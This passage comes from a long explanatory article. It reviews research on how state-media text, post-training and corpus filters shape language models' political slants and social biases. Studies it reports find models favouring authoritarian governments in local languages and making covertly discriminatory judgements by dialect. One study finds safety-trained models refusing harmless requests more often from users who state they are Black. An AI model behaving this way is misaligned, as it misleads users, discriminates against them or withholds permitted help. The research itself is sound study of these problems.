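| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0% | 95.5% |
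| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

About 30,000 pages are enough to make up 17.8% of the Uyghur text. The Uyghur pages that don't come from controlled outlets come from ungraded ones. The Norwegian and Māori pages come entirely from independent public broadcasters, so a high share doesn't always mean propaganda.

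Publishing volume also affects which government's account of a dispute appears more often in a model's training data. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state-controlled outlets with only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. Software extracted individual facts from the articles and sorted them into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained only facts from Russian outlets. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The counts were much closer in the two countries' own languages, at 31,000 Russian articles and 17,951 Ukrainian ones. The comparison leaves out private newspapers, which also contribute coverage of Crimea to training data.

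### Retrieving one side of a border dispute

State media can also affect an answer through retrieval. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. They asked the model to name the country each territory belongs to, in English and in the language of each claimant. For Crimea, that means English, Russian and Ukrainian. A consistent model would name the same country in every language.

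The researchers varied which articles the model received with each question. In one arrangement, questions in Russian retrieved articles only from Russian state media, and questions in Ukrainian only from Ukrainian state media. In the other, the search for every question covered all the claimants' state media. They ran each arrangement once with the outlets' English articles and once with their home-language articles. With four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B), this made 16 combinations.

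When models retrieved one country's media, their answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. The bias measure compares how often answers agree with Wikipedia when questions are in the language of the country that controls the disputed territory with how often they agree when questions are in the other claimants' languages. The relative difference between these rates exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R when they received English articles from a single country. Those articles are written for foreigners and may argue the country's case more forcefully, or the models may be more influenced by English text. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

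Searching all claimants' media together made the answers less biased and more consistent across languages, for every model and both kinds of article. It also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which Li and colleagues use as their measure of factuality. Retrieving state media lowered that agreement in eight of the 16 combinations, raised it in two and made little difference in six. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in seven of eight, but that comparison favours Wikipedia because its articles are both the source retrieved and the standard used to judge the answers.

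The four models date from 2024, and an ordinary web search would rarely return only state media. The results therefore show that one-sided sources can change an answer, but not how often this happens to users.

### Official wording on unofficial sites

Counting pages by web address misses official text that other sites have copied. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched for the official wording instead. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), combines five studies of China with a sixth on 37 other countries.

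The first study compared two collections of Chinese text with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. One collection contained 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to scripts that the central government instructs newspapers to print. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

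To find copied text, the researchers split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and calculated how many sequences two documents share. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, their measure is

similarity = (sequences in both) ÷ √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

Suppose a scripted article has 400 sequences, a web page has 900, and they share 120. The page then repeats 30% of the article. Their similarity is 120 divided by the square root of 400 × 900, or 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. When two research assistants checked pairs with scores from 0.2 to 0.3, one judged that 85.6% involved copying and the other 94.8%.

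The search matched 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while for documents about football or the weather it was close to the average. A model's training data from this corpus would therefore contain official wording most often on the subjects the government cares about most.

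Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading novels. A filter that removed every known government and news site would therefore leave most of the matching documents in the corpus.

The 1.64% counts pages that contain official wording, which are not necessarily propaganda. Most share only some passages with a scripted article, and many combine unrelated items from one website. Waight and colleagues think more of the matches come from standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese web than from direct copying from newspapers.

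They also point out that there are 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. But they identified the matching documents by their wording and the Wikipedia pages by their web addresses. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, they found it in 0.13% of the documents, which reduces the ratio to about 12.

State-controlled media can affect chatbot answers without any plan to influence chatbots. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to do this, though they expect attempts in future.

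### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers in the second study looked for traces of official text in the companies' models. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage that appeared often in its training data. The researchers selected 1,000 sequences of 20 words that were typical of the official articles and 1,000 that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each sequence and compared its continuation with the remaining ten.

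They measured edit distance, the number of single-character additions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and divided it by the length of the longer text. Three changes in a ten-character ending give 0.3, and they counted anything below 0.4 as memorised. By this standard, three GPT and two Claude models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, rates at least as high as those for the ordinary phrases.

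Official language is repetitive, so a model might correctly predict the ending of an official phrase it had never seen. To test this, Waight and colleagues looked up the openings of the phrases in about 9.5 million Chinese web documents. They found only one continuation for 44% of the ordinary openings, compared with 6.5% of the official ones. The official phrases should therefore have been harder to predict, so they were likely in the models' training data. The test cannot show how much official text the training data contained or which sites it came from.

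### Training a model on scripted news

Memorising a slogan need not change a model's answers about politics. For the third study, the researchers altered a model's training themselves. They used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, which had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining in three separate versions:

- one on scripted news articles
- one on unscripted articles from Chinese newspapers, which the state also controls, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
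- one on ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, without close matches to the official articles

All three versions then received the same post-training on 6,706 example tasks and answers, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 Chinese-language questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training. If the extra Chinese text had no effect, each version should give the more favourable answer about half the time.

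After 6,400 training examples of scripted news, the model's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When the question was whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both described it as an autocratic country. The version trained on unscripted news answered that it was not and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

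The 80% comes from a comparison with the original Llama, which knew hardly any Chinese. Any Chinese text would change such a model, so this comparison overstates the effect of the scripts. The differences between the three versions are more informative. The scripted and unscripted articles cover similar subjects, so the difference between those two versions suggests that the wording and emphasis of the scripts have an effect of their own.

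The effect also depended on the language of the question. It was strong in Chinese and carried over more to Japanese, which shares many tokens with Chinese, than to Russian or Spanish. English answers also shifted, but less.

An anonymous referee for Nature objected that a commercial corpus mixes official text with neutral and critical text, while this model was trained on almost nothing but propaganda. Waight and colleagues replied that only one of the three versions was trained on scripted news, that post-training came afterwards, and that official wording makes up a large part of the Chinese political text in CulturaX. They agree that they cannot reproduce a company's training. Text near the end of pretraining tends to influence a model more than earlier text, and in their experiment the official articles came late. To save computing power, they also trained a small set of additional weights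 instead of adjusting all of the model's weights. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

Of the six studies, only this one changes the training data, so it provides the best evidence of cause and effect. It does not show how large the effect is in a commercial chatbot.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If official Chinese text has its strongest effect on answers in Chinese, a commercial chatbot should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers registered this prediction in advance and tested it on GPT-3.5 in their fourth study. They asked it 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries, each in both languages. They then translated the answers so that each pair was in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which had originally been in Chinese.

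For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For the other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance, although they leaned clearly towards the Chinese answer on some of these questions and towards the English answer on others.

The percentages measure how often one answer is more favourable, not how much more favourable it is, so a slightly milder description of China's parliament counts as much as a denial that the country is an autocracy. They also don't measure the answers' accuracy.

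The researchers next used language models as judges so they could compare more models and countries. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. For each company, this difference appeared more often in the more capable model. Several models were also more favourable in Chinese about Russia and North Korea, but they showed no clear pattern for Britain and the United States.

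Researchers' blunt questions about dictatorship may not resemble what people type, so the fifth study used 822 Chinese prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 similar questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the commercial models again answered more favourably in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat begin with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such prompts to ChatGPT, 46 were requests to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and 29 were requests for information or an opinion. A slant can therefore also end up in documents that users share with others. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so they may not be typical.

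### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, researchers tested whether the pattern holds outside China. English, Spanish and Arabic are poor test cases because several countries publish in each, so they chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, such as Iceland, Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. They asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's institutions and leaders, in its main language and in English, and had a language model choose the more favourable answer. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual rating by Reporters Without Borders.

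The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable of the two. In the countries with the freest media, the answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language answer was somewhat more critical.

Countries with little press freedom often have fewer web pages in their languages, and a model's answers may be vaguer or more polite in a language it handles badly. Two checks make this explanation less likely. The researchers left out languages that GPT-4o translated poorly, and they asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. If answers were simply more polite in Turkmen, they should have been more favourable to the United States as well. The link with press freedom generally did not appear for either country, although answers in the languages of less free countries did favour China somewhat. The main result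 also held with other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by publication the models it tested were out of date, so the researchers reran their audits on models current in spring 2026. Good Authority reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern across 38 countries. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89, which is very strong. Squaring it gives 0.79, so a straight line based on press freedom would account for 79% of the differences between countries. Every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed official phrases far more often than the older ones had.

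Text from public institutions can be useful as well as slanted. Waight and colleagues also asked three models at what age children should receive particular vaccines, in the main languages of 59 countries. The models most often gave the American schedule, whatever the language. Where the national schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the correct national age an estimated 8% of the time for languages with 60% of their speakers in that country, and 16.8% of the time for languages with 98%. The more closely a language is tied to one country, the more that country's institutions seem to shape the answers, on vaccines as well as politics.

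### Other explanations for the gap between languages

The experiments comparing Chinese and English answers vary only the language of the question. Changing the language brings in everything the model has learned from text in that language, not just state media. The link with press freedom is a correlation. The claim that state control of the media causes the gap therefore depends on ruling out other explanations.

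Chinese text might favour the government even without scripted news, because many of its writers share the government's views. The training experiment partly supports this, since ordinary web pages also made Llama's answers more favourable to the government. Waight and colleagues respond that scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar subjects. They also count censorship as state control, because it keeps out criticism that people would otherwise have published. That is reasonable, but it makes their claim harder to test, because no corpus contains the text that censorship prevented.

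The comparison across 37 countries is weak evidence against the explanation that people everywhere write warmly about their own country. If they did, answers in Norwegian or Danish should also have been more favourable to Norway or Denmark than answers in English, and they were not. However, a free press publishes a lot of criticism of its government, so the pattern across countries may come from negative coverage where the media are free as well as from praise where the state controls them.

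The model judges might also have distorted the results, such as by favouring the style of one language. The researchers had each pair of answers judged twice, once with both in English and once with both in the other language. For the China audit, they also used a sample of human judgements to correct for the judges' errors, and the estimates barely changed. In the study of 37 countries, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models' answers similarly. The strongest reason to trust the China result is that nine people who did not know the original language of GPT-3.5's answers found the same gap in them.

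Post-training is harder to rule out. Waight and colleagues argue that it changes weights that all languages share, and that American companies are unlikely to train their models to admire authoritarian governments. On that view, post-training should narrow the gap, and any gap that remains must come from pretraining. But companies do not reveal how much of their post-training is in Chinese. If most of it is in English, it may correct English answers more than Chinese ones. In the Llama experiment, scripted news had a weaker effect when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that the language of post-training matters.

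A developer can also add a slant. The researchers compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company under Chinese regulation. DeepSeek-R1 gave the more favourable answer to 99% of the questions about China, across English and Chinese. American companies could instead reduce the gap between languages, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers it. Waight and colleagues object that this would remove only the visible symptom, because the state's text would still be in the training data.

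## What later training changes and what it leaves

A pretrained model may continue a sentence about immigrants with an insult, while the chatbot made from it will usually decline to insult anyone. The associations behind the insult mostly remain after post-training, as the tests of Olmo 2 showed, and they can still affect answers to questions that don't seem to involve prejudice.

### What raters can see

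The example answers used in post-training include refusals, in which the assistant declines to write a racist joke. For the stage that compares better and worse answers, many developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices of the raters, who may be people or other models. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

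P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is 50% if their scores are equal and 88% if the first scores 2 points higher. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score high. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model's probabilities, because training on the score alone tends to produce strange text. The penalty also helps preserve any association that the ratings did not target.

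Raters can mark down a prejudice only if they notice it in the answers they are rating. Suppose parents ask a chatbot to suggest a career for their child, and it suggests nursing for 40 of 100 girls and 5 of 100 boys. Each answer looks harmless by itself, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of them.

A model shows open prejudice when it answers a question about a named group with a prejudiced claim, such as that women are bad managers. It shows hidden prejudice when it treats a group differently in response to a question that only implies the group, or names it but seems to be about something else. Researchers also call these explicit and implicit, or overt and covert, prejudice.

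Post-training works well against overt bias. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the pretrained models produced completions that favoured the in-group and disparaged other groups, but only some of the models with post-training did. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a 2026 study of clinical decisions, also describes post-training as effective against hate speech and overt stereotypes. This is a real improvement for users, who see a chatbot's answers but not its weights.

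### One tweet in two dialects

The best-known test of hidden prejudice used models that are now old. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into Standard American English. In one pair, the writer is glad to wake from bad dreams because "they be feelin too real" or because "they feel too real". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". For each adjective they calculated

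association = average of log [ p(adjective | African American version) ÷ p(adjective | Standard version) ]

A positive value means that the dialect makes the adjective likelier. The prompts never mention race.

The adjectives came from surveys, the first in 1933, in which Americans picked the words that best described various ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked to the dialect most closely resembled the 1933 answers, and were on average more negative than those in any of the surveys. Yet when asked about African Americans by name, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

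The researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human ratings, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the open adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of the hidden ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be chance. In their discussion, the researchers state that models trained on human ratings have stronger hidden prejudice, but this comparison found no significant change in strength either. The gap between open and hidden prejudice widened because the open adjectives became more favourable.

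The dialect also affected the models' decisions. Given a tweet as the only evidence in a trial, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Courts don't decide cases on such evidence, so these figures show the direction of the bias but not its size in practice. Further tests with Appalachian English and error-ridden text suggest that a general bias against non-standard writing doesn't explain the results.

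Hofmann and colleagues argue that hidden prejudice survives because developers are unaware of it. Developers know about open racism, so they filter it out of the training data and have raters mark it down. The commonly used sets of rated answers contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of different dialects equally.

### Passing one test and failing another

GPT-4 did very well on tests of open prejudice. Some questions in BBQ, the multiple-choice test, describe two people and ask which one did not work hard enough, without giving the information needed to answer. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time (Bai, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, 2024 preprint, published in PNAS in 2025).

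They then gave GPT-4 and seven other chat models a sorting task adapted from psychology. The model receives a list of words and writes one of two group labels after each. If N counts words, the score for gender and school subjects is

bias = N(girl, humanities) ÷ N(girl) + N(boy, science) ÷ N(boy) − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them sciences. That gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another run, choosing between "black" and "white", it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. The bias was weaker, but did not disappear, when African names replaced the colour words, so some of it may reflect the symbolism of the two colours.

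Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes produced a measurable bias. The models' decisions were biased in a similar way. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. The models declined to answer in only 20% of the decision tests, probably because the questions don't look like questions about prejudice.

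Higher sorting scores also predicted discriminatory decisions, with each additional point multiplying the odds by about 2.7. But Bai and colleagues put both tasks in the same prompt, so the first answer may have influenced the second. They don't recommend aiming for a score of zero, because a model without these associations might fail to recognise a stereotype when a user writes one.

### Newer models and attempted repairs

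In March 2026, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues repeated the dialect experiment on a small scale with Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini (*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*). Each model read 15 sentences in both dialects and picked adjectives for the writer from a list of six. Claude Haiku picked "lazy" for ten of the African American versions and three of the standard ones. Asked whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it chose janitor 14 times for the African American versions and eight times for the standard ones. Llama's choice of adjectives differed clearly between the dialects, but its choice of jobs differed little. Phi-4 Mini showed the smallest differences overall.

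The researchers also tried three changes to the prompts. They told the model to ignore dialect and stereotypes, told it to reason step by step about possible bias, or had one copy of the model answer, a second criticise the answer and a third revise it. A separate language model graded every answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table gives the average grade for African American English minus the average for Standard English, so a positive number means more bias in answers about the African American versions.

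| Model | No change | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The fairness instruction helped Claude Haiku but made Llama slightly worse, and only criticism and revision narrowed the gap in all three models. With 15 sentences and a language model as the grader, small differences in the table mean little. Some pairs also differ in more than dialect. One writer is "exhausted" in the standard version and "tired as hell" in the other, so a reader might judge the swearing instead of the grammar.

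In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets from the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They divided the average difference between the two versions by the standard deviation of those differences; 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. When the models rated each tweet separately, the standard versions scored higher on "articulation" by 0.59 to 0.69. When the models saw both versions together, most gaps grew, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. Bai and colleagues had likewise found less bias when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. An employer who uses a chatbot to rank applicants is asking for the kind of comparison that brings out more bias.

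Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the gap in these comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann's result that open prejudice had lessened. But Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a text and asked for ratings of it. A low rating for the "sophistication" of an informal tweet is also weaker evidence of prejudice than a harsher criminal sentence for its author.

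Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct the problem directly by further training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two scores shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. Results were no more consistent when it compared tweets side by side.

A chatbot can also rewrite a user's dialect without judging the user. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open chat models with 14 to 70 billion weights. The models were more likely to continue in Standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English, most strongly after double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Shifting the models' activations towards the dialect as they ran, without retraining, improved the match about twice as much as the best alternative. None of these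 2026 studies included the leading models of that year.

### Younger women on the web and in résumés

Stereotypes are easier to check when official statistics exist for comparison. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce don't differ systematically in age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) nevertheless found that women were portrayed as younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. On the film site IMDb, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. The text model GPT-2 Large, which had no post-training, had the same slant. The more strongly it associated a role such as "intern" or "chairman" with men, the more strongly it associated that role with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles.

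The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. They matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age group. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less relevant experience.

ChatGPT also scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men. The effect is small, but a small difference can decide who makes a shortlist when most scores are close together.

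This evidence shows that ChatGPT's bias resembles the web's. Guilbeault and colleagues did not train a model on corrected text, so they can't say how much of the 1.6 years comes from the corpus. ChatGPT shows less bias in other office tasks. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, a 2026 study of applications for surgical training, found no significant difference between letters for men and women in length or broad measures of language. The letters differed slightly in a few categories of words, such as personal pronouns.

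### Why a lower score may not mean a fairer model

Most bias tests present a sentence on its own, but people use chatbots in longer conversations. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, measured the effect of adding one sentence. They asked five open models to fill in "he" or "she" in test sentences. In one, a mechanic of unknown gender tells a customer that the repair is finished, and the missing pronoun refers to the mechanic. In some runs, an earlier sentence referred to the customer's car as "her car" or "his car", which reveals nothing about the mechanic.

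Without the extra sentence, four of the five models chose pronouns that followed human stereotypes about the roles. With it, that correlation mostly disappeared, and in most models the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had looked almost neutral on single sentences, but the irrelevant pronoun affected it especially strongly. In 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, a statistical test found a dependence that simple repetition of the pronoun could not explain. A bias score from isolated sentences may therefore be too high or too low for the same model in conversation.

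Averages can also mislead. Harsh Kumar's *Lost in Translation* (October 2026) compared ten open chat models in eight languages, using 362 English test items and their machine translations. An item scores 0.5 if the model gives the stereotyped version and its opposite the same probability. The average was 0.536 in English and lower in every other language, down to 0.505 in Swahili. Rewording the English items moved their average by only about 0.008, so wording alone doesn't explain the drops in Swahili, Hindi and Korean.

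An average closer to neutral in Swahili doesn't show that the models are fairer in that language, because opposite preferences can cancel out. Suppose a model scores 0.7 and 0.6 on two items in English, and 0.8 and 0.2 in Swahili. Its average falls from 0.65 to a neutral 0.5, although its preferences are stronger. Something similar happened in the real data. Scores on single items lay about 0.12 from neutral in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in the other languages, except Hindi, where longer sentences dilute the measure.

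Items' scores in English correlated only weakly with their scores in translation (0.23, compared with 0.48 when the items were reworded in English). When the Hindi items were reworded in Hindi, the correlation was 0.84, so the Hindi scores are stable but follow a different pattern from the English ones. Most of the items were written for American stereotypes, so they can't be used to test whether the models have absorbed other prejudices from Hindi or Swahili text.

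Mistakes in the testing software can also hide bias. When Kumar deliberately read StereoSet's labels backwards and assigned the BBQ answers to the wrong roles, the software gave no warning, the English average fell to 0.49, and the models appeared slightly anti-stereotypical.

### Slants that post-training adds

Raters and company rules can introduce preferences that the corpus did not contain. Qwen 2.5, for example, began to favour China only after post-training. Reward models are one way this happens. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Mire and colleagues in which reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English. A chatbot trained on such scores learns to avoid the dialect, even if nobody at the company intended that.

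Post-training may also overcorrect a bias. In the decision tests by Bai and colleagues, the chat models favoured gay candidates, the reverse of the usual prejudice. Rules against homophobic answers are a plausible cause, but the researchers didn't test the same models before post-training.

Chatbots can refuse some users more often than others. Haq and Saldías asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user introduced himself as a Black man. When the instruction was in African American English and did not mention race, they almost never refused, but their completions were more negative, particularly about politics and religion. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with a language model's help, so real speakers might get different results.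 Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes the models react too strongly to explicit words such as "Black". The models may refuse harmless requests from a user who states his race, and they give less protection against hostile content to one who only writes in the dialect.

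## How filters choose text, and whom they exclude

Filters keep pages out of the corpus before a model learns from it, while post-training corrects the model afterward. For their survey *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers no longer describe their filters well enough for anyone to reproduce them. Three kinds of filter are well documented: lists of forbidden words, classifiers that detect toxic language, and classifiers that look for pages resembling texts the developer considers good.

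### Lists of forbidden words

When building C4, Google's researchers removed every page that contained even one word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words", according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019).

Long pages are more likely to contain such a word by chance. According to figures from Dodge and colleagues, the list removed 7.6% of C4's documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of its tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the pages that stayed.

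The rule also ignores what a page means, so it can remove a clinic's advice on safe sex because it contains a listed word, yet keep a politely worded essay arguing that some race is inferior. Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed a disproportionate amount of text about LGBTQ+ identities, as well as the text in African American English mentioned earlier.

Different word lists match different pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two lists on samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. The most frequent matches for the C4 list, which they call the Shutterstock list, were sexual words such as "porn" and "nude", and "dick", which is also a man's name. The most frequent matches for the other list, taken from a collection of slurs called Hatebase, included "slave", "blacks", "married to" and "of white". Filtering with that list would remove pages such as a history of the slave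 trade and some wedding announcements.

Some developers now apply word lists to web addresses. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed pages whose address contained a banned word or part of a word. An article that quotes an obscenity can then stay in the data, but parts of words can match by accident. A rule that looked for "sex" anywhere in an address would also remove sites with "Essex" in their address.

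### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier takes account of all the words in a text. Its developers collect thousands of online comments, have people mark the toxic ones, and train software to predict the marks. In the simplest version, the software learns a weight for each word, adds up the weights in a sentence and converts the sum z into a probability:

P(toxic) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Suppose a classifier starts every sentence at −3 and has learned a weight of 4 for "idiot". "My brother is an idiot" then has a sum of 1, which gives a 0.73 probability of being toxic. If many of the toxic comments in the training examples were insults against gay people, the classifier may also have learned a weight of 1.5 for "gay". "My gay brother is an idiot" then gets 0.92. With a cutoff of 0.8, the filter keeps the first sentence and removes the second. These weights are invented. Larger classifiers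 also use word order, but any classifier can pick up such associations from its examples.

Toxicity classifiers differ widely in what they flag. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested three that developers have used on training data. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, Profanity-check 2,155, and the classifier used for the Dolma corpus 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did. A developer who picks one is therefore also choosing which kinds of harmful text to look for.

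### The lottery behind GPT-3

A quality classifier can use the same mathematics with different training examples. Developers choose a reference set, such as Wikipedia, and train the classifier to tell it apart from random web pages, without labeling individual pages as good or bad. A page's score s is the estimated probability that it came from the reference set.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3. The filter's reference set included Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, a corpus of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. For each page, the software drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − s, where s was the page's score. A page with a low score could therefore still be kept.

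In a classical Pareto distribution, no draw is smaller than 1, so this rule would keep practically every page. But the function that Brown and colleagues used, according to the documentation of NumPy, a mathematics library for the Python programming language, draws from a shifted version that starts at zero. With parameter 9 its density is 9 ÷ (x + 1)^10. Integrating this from 1 − s to infinity gives the chance of keeping a page:

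P(keep) = (2 − s)^−9

| Score s | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 91% |
| 1 | 100% |

About 424 of every 1,000 pages that score 0.9 enter the corpus, compared with 26 of every 1,000 that score 0.5. The selection is partly random so that a few pages unlike the reference set still get in.

The parameter sets how strict the filter is. *The Pile* (2021) used the same rule with its own classifier and set the parameter to 3, which kept 24% of its crawl. It reports that a setting of 9 would have kept 6%.

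### School newspapers and unreliable news

OpenAI did not release its classifier, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They also examined an open copy of WebText and found that 1% of its web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and The Guardian at the top. Reddit users chose the links in WebText by voting, and in 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

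The researchers then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. All the writers were students, so differences in scores could not come from comparing professionals with amateurs. The researchers matched each school to census data and used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. A doubling of an area's median home value was associated with an average score one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree.

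These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the differences between schools. But the lottery can enlarge them. For example, raising a page's score from 0.5 to 0.51 increases its chance of being kept from 2.6% to 2.8%, a relative increase of 6%.

Subject and style had much larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The regression on schools did not control for subject or length. Pupils in richer areas may write longer articles or cover more politics, which could fully explain their higher scores. Even so, their articles would still be more likely to get into the corpus.

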